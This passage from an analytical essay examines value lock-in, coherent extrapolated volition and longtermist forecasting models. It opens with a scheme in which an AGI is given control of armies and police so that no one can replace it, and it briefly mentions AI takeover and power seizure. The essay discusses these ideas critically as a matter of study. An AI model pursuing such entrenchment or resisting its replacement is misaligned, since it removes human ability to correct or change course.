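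1. A dominant power, or an alliance, writes down the values it wants to preserve, perhaps as a long constitution.
2. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to want to enforce it.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places and repairs any copy that differs from the rest.
4. It uses the original to check that later versions, which learn as they work, still have the same goal.
5. It gives the AGI enough control over armies and police to stop anyone from replacing it.

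They concluded that such an institution could probably last for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

Step 3 is the most secure. Suppose there are three copies, and a given bit in each has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong between checks. If the errors are independent, the chance that two copies are wrong, and a majority vote therefore preserves the error, is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. With five copies, it is about one in 10¹⁷. The calculation doesn't cover anything that damages every copy at once, such as a saboteur who runs the checks.

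Step 2 is much less certain, because nobody has yet shown how to give an AI a complicated goal and be sure that it has adopted exactly that goal. A mistake here could still lock in values that nobody chose.

A preserved goal is also useful only if the machine keeps applying it in the same way. Finnveden and his coauthors raised this problem, value drift, themselves. If engineers can separate an AGI's goals from the rest of its thinking, new facts shouldn't alter them. But human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions, mixed up with everything else a person knows, and an AGI built like that might change its values as it learned. Step 4 is supposed to deal with this. The philosopher William MacAskill develops the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and compares the step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

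Madison's ghost could not decide whether a merged mind may vote once or twice until somebody had explained what a merged mind was, and an explanation long enough for him to judge the case well might change his opinions about other things. An AGI restarted after ten thousand years could have the same weakness. Its owners could brief several copies in different ways and see whether they reached the same verdict. Disagreement would reveal the drift, but it wouldn't show which copy had the original values.

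### Rulers who never die

MacAskill adds mechanisms that work on people as well as institutions. Death has always limited how long a ruler's values could last. He imagines a Stalin who could copy his own mind and fill the Politburo, the army and the police with the copies. He thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely if outsiders had left it alone.

Stalin seems a poor choice to copy because he wanted to be in charge himself. Each copy would presumably want the same for itself, and would have reason to fear the others, knowing how Stalin treated rivals. Copying works better for a goal that doesn't refer to whoever holds it, such as enforcing a certain constitution, because machines that share such a goal would be working toward the same outcome.

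Rulers might also design the next generation. According to MacAskill, most future minds will probably be AIs, whose makers can choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to do the same for children. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens who were certain to approve of him. Even without a dictator, a society that gave all its children its current moral opinions could lose an important cause of moral change, the disagreement of young people with their elders. If parents had been able to do this in 1950, the sexual morality of the time might have lasted much longer, even after the contraceptive pill arrived.

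Adults could also fix their own values in place. A believer might make himself unable to doubt his religion, or make himself want to obey a certain teacher and want never to lose that desire. A forecaster who knew about these changes could predict his later choices unusually well. People do something milder when they take vows, though some later break them.

### Competition, shocks and second thoughts

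History seems to count against the idea that technology could fix values in place, because hardly any value system has lasted even a thousand years unchanged. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball is also unpredictable while the wheel spins, though it always comes to rest. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks past change guarantees future change. But friction stops the ball, and MacAskill still needs to show that something would stop values from changing.

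His main candidate for fixing values in place is technological maturity, when people have invented nearly everything worth inventing. New technology would then stop disrupting governments and customs. This would also remove the basis of Popper's argument, which concerned only the part of history that depends on the growth of knowledge. But nobody knows how far away technological maturity is, or how to recognize it. A century without discoveries might mean that nothing was left to find, or only that the authorities had effectively discouraged research.

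Competition could undo a lock-in before then. A country that sacrificed growth for its founding values might lose ground to one that didn't, as Hanson expected less productive em clans to do. MacAskill describes two ways this pressure might end. One power could dominate the world, or defense could become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anybody else. He admits that castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but he thinks the distances between stars might give them a permanent one. If so, whoever settled a star system first could keep it. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies, so settlement could begin soon after machines made the technology possible.

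Safety from conquest removes only one cause of changing values, though. Japan was hard to invade for most of its history, and the Japanese still changed their minds about many things.

Better forecasting and engineering should also protect a regime from floods, epidemics and its own mistakes, but they might not protect it from another civilization. MacAskill thinks it about as likely as not that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if life on Earth ended. If aliens are that common, a surviving human regime would probably meet them at some point, and it could hardly have planned for their weapons or ideas.

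Rulers need not solve all of these problems at once. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years, uses them to make itself secure for another twenty, and uses those to gain forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risks fall. If the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each period, and the periods start at ten years and double in length each time, it has a 35% chance of lasting through ten periods, or about 10,000 years. If the 10% risk applied to every decade instead, it would have practically no chance of lasting that long. If the risk halved each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it would have an 81% chance of never losing power.

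MacAskill's own historical example suggests a limit. He thinks the American founders may have preserved some of their liberal values for a very long time, if the United States goes on to shape the world after AGI. But their Constitution also protected slavery, and Americans later removed that protection. Massachusetts's ban on selling contraceptives to unmarried people stood for decades under much the same constitutional text that the Supreme Court later used to strike it down. Someone who correctly predicted in 1790 that the Constitution would last would have learned little from that about how Americans would live.

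People might also decide not to lock anything in. A dictator could give up power, and two countries could sign a treaty that machines enforced for only thirty years. MacAskill doubts that everyone will be so restrained, because a person who is sure of his values may think it reckless to let others replace them. He cites Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and the English monarchs who tried to force their own religion on everyone. These cases are good evidence that people will try to lock in their values, but weaker evidence that they will succeed. Mary I's Catholic restoration ended soon after she died, though future rulers might find a way to avoid death.

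Openness is also at a disadvantage because it lasts only if every generation chooses it again. If each generation had a 2% chance of closing off the alternatives for good, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of the next fifty would do so. A society could protect itself by having machines enforce a ban on permanent rule. The ban would itself be a lock-in, but it would make people's choices harder to predict by guaranteeing that they could keep changing their minds.

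Karnofsky used lock-in in his argument that this may be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he lists it among the weakest parts of that argument and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden's mechanisms and MacAskill's additions have since made the idea much more precise. They make a strong case that lock-in is possible but a weaker case that it is likely, because its likelihood depends on what powerful people decide to do.

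### Whose values prevail

Lock-in helps a forecaster only after the contest over values has ended. Suppose four groups have equal chances of winning, and the forecaster is 90% confident that two of them would preserve marriage for the next thousand years and 90% confident that the other two would abolish it. Before the contest ends, the chance that people still marry in a thousand years is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%. Once the forecaster knows which group won, they can be 90% confident about whether marriage will survive.

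The prediction for the year 3000 thus depends on a prediction about the next few decades, and such predictions have gone badly so far. *AI 2027* underestimated how fast Washington would move and overestimated how fast Beijing would, and both errors were clear within two years of publication. Ordinarily such errors matter less over time, because later events outweigh the effects of one election or committee vote, but under lock-in they would matter permanently.

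MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by only about a third by the end of this century. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so the typical error would still be √(2/3), or about 82%, of its current size. He expects most of the fall to come from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover, such as a concentration of power among people. His figure is a personal judgment about how good or bad the future will be. Someone could be fairly sure that the future will be good without having any idea whether people will marry in it.

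### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed a way to avoid choosing the winning values in advance. He suggested that the first superintelligence should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be, and should act only where those wishes agree. His simplest example is a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes this decision from Fred's volition, which is for box B.

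Most cases are less clear, and Yudkowsky named three ways an answer might be uncertain. The first, "spread", is unpredictability. Someone may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random or too hard to calculate, so even a perfect extrapolation gives a range of wishes. The second, "muddle", is inconsistency. If a person would reject a banana when offered one, but complain if nobody offered one, there is no right answer. The same is true of a woman who would regret having a child and equally regret not having one, though that choice matters much more.

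"Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B at once if someone opened it. Other wishes would seem obvious only after long education and argument, and some might remain incomprehensible no matter how patiently anyone explained them. Vinge's goldfish has this last problem. Distance can be large even when spread is zero, because a superhuman mind might be certain what Fred would come to want and still be unable to make him understand it.

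Yudkowsky wanted the machine to be more reluctant to act on people's wishes when many of those wishes varied widely or were muddled. He also wanted it to require more agreement to steer people into a narrow range of futures than to rule a few futures out, so that preventing a catastrophe would be easier to justify than prescribing a way of life.

A machine that acts on what better-informed people would want is an attractive proposal for what to build, but it helps a forecaster very little. It would set the future on a fixed course, as Bostrom describes, without specifying where that course leads. If people in 1900 had known such a machine was coming, they could have predicted what it would do about marriage only by predicting what better-informed people would think of marriage, which was already the hard question.

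There may not even be one result to predict. MacAskill points out that people who can alter their own beliefs may end up with different beliefs depending on which alterations they make first. Someone who strengthens her loyalty to her family and then studies moral philosophy could reach different conclusions from someone who does it in the other order, though both could honestly say they had thought it through. If extrapolation works like this, whoever chooses the order has a good deal of influence over the result.

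### Whether planning makes sense

Bostrom objected to strong unknowability on practical grounds. If nobody can know anything about life after the Singularity, nobody can say that one way of bringing it about will turn out better than another, so people would have no reason to try to steer it. They would still have reason to avoid near-term harm, since a reckless company may hurt people next year, but the centuries after that would have no bearing on what they should do.

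Someone who holds strong unknowability has to give up the idea that planning for the far future is worthwhile. This doesn't prove the view false, because such planning might be pointless. But Vinge did not want to give up that idea. In 1993 he hoped that people could set the starting conditions, which makes sense only if some conditions are more likely than others to lead to a good outcome.

The weaker and more plausible worry is that our influence fades. Longtermists, who base their priorities on the very distant future, have to show that it fades slowly enough. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney models how slowly it would have to fade. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. One funds public health programs that provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other funds research on preventing pandemics that could end civilization, which slightly raises the chance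 that civilization still exists a thousand years from now, the point at which the model begins.

In any year after that, something may happen that cancels the difference the research made. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilization it saved. Or, if civilization had died out, another intelligent species could have arisen and built a new one, so that the world would have ended up with a civilization either way. If such events arrive at a constant rate of r per year, the probability that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). The expected value of the research is then

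EV = p × ∫ (vₑ + vₛ · n(t)) · e^(−rt) dt,

with the integral running from year 0 to the time when the universe can no longer support life. Here p is the change in the probability of survival, vₑ is the yearly value of civilization on Earth, vₛ is its yearly value at each settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars that people have settled by year t. If they never leave the solar system, the term with the stars drops out and Earth's habitability sets the end date.

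If r = 0.001, meaning a 0.1% chance of cancellation each year, about 37% (e^(−1)) of the original effect is expected to survive after 1,000 years on the model's clock, and less than 0.005% after 10,000 years. The table gives the value of the pandemic research as a multiple of the value of the health programs, using Tarsney's default numbers.

| Yearly chance of cancellation | Effect left after 1,000 years | Value if people settle the stars | Value if they stay near Earth |
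|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 0.001% | 99% | 33,000 | 0.0012 |

The research beats the health programs if r, the yearly rate of cancellation, is below about 0.000135 with space settlement or about 0.000000012 without it. The second rate means about one cancellation in 83 million years, which is very hard to believe for a civilization on a single planet.

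These thresholds depend heavily on p, which Tarsney sets at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He gets this figure by assuming that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could improve its chance of survival by one percentage point, which he calls very pessimistic. If $1 million reduces the risk by one in ten billion, and people near Earth eventually produce a hundred times as much value as they do now, the research is worth more than the health programs even without space travel whenever r is below about 0.6% a year. At 0.1%, it would be worth about six times as much.

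Nobody knows r either, and this uncertainty strengthens the longtermist's case. Suppose r is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a million. After 10,000 years, almost none of the effect remains in the first case and 99% remains in the second, so on average about half survives. Tarsney finds that the research is worth at least 47 times as much as the health programs if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is no more than one in a million. He worries, reasonably, that such conclusions rest on tiny chances of enormous benefits.

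The model applies less well to values. Tarsney suspects that changes to values and institutions are easier to reverse than extinction, and also easier for someone else to bring about later. If a campaign ends a cruel practice that people would have abandoned fifty years later anyway, its effect lasts fifty years. Lock-in is the claim that technology could bring r close to zero for values as well. A campaign over values just before lock-in could then matter a great deal, while the same campaign a few centuries earlier would probably have had no lasting effect.

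### Noisy forecasts

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad doubts that most decisions have large and predictable effects on the distant future. Many effects that we would expect to last don't. Economists compared the parts of Japan and Vietnam that American bombers hit hardest with the parts they hit least, and found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption half a century after the bombing. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their prewar populations by the mid-1950s. The possible exceptions are few and disputed. For example, some evidence suggests that societies that adopted the plough came to divide work more sharply between men and women.

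Thorstad also gives reasons to distrust long-range forecasts. Hardly anyone has tested forecasts over centuries, and professional forecasters are mostly unwilling to look that far ahead. Predicting whether the world will be better is also harder than predicting a single quantity. A charity may know roughly how many malaria deaths its bed nets will prevent, but the nets also affect population, economic growth and what governments provide, and some of these effects may be good and others bad.

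He concludes that possible good and bad effects will often largely cancel out, and he borrows a formula from the economists Gabaix and Laibson to show why. Suppose that before looking at any evidence we think an act is as likely to be harmful as beneficial. A forecast then puts its benefit at s. Our revised estimate should be D × s, where

D = 1 / (1 + noise variance / prior variance).

The noise variance measures how far forecasts tend to miss, and the prior variance measures how much acts really differ in their effects. If the noise variance is nine times the prior variance, D is 0.1, and a forecast of 100 lives saved should count as 10.

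A longtermist can use the same formula in reply. D reaches zero only if the noise is infinite, as strong unknowability would require, so a forecast with any information in it still gives some reason to act. If the stakes are a million times larger than those of the alternative, even a D of 0.001 leaves a strong reason. The reply works less well when the forecaster may be biased, because the formula assumes that errors in both directions are equally likely. Bias is a real danger for people who enjoy thinking about the far future.

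The evidence from bombed cities is also less relevant if lock-in is coming. Those cities recovered in a world where every generation could rebuild and change course, and MacAskill argues that technology may end that ability. But this is only a reason to discount the evidence from the cities. It adds no new evidence, since nobody has yet seen a society lock in its values.

Thorstad accepts that some long-range plans may make sense. His example is the Space Guard Survey, which since the 1990s has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometer wide, at a cost of $70 million. Astronomers can predict an asteroid's orbit, and preventing a collision is useful whatever people later choose. A plan to give future people better values has neither advantage, because planners would have to predict what those people would otherwise have valued and judge which values are better.

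Someone who wants to prevent a lock-in by stopping a small group from using AI to seize a government needs to forecast only the next decade or two of politics, not what people will want afterwards. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) surveys steps that people could take now, but presents them as "just potential actions" that nobody has examined in depth. A later response, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, calls MacAskill's arguments "surprisingly robust" and expects such steps to help on average if this century has lasting effects, although many of them may do nothing.
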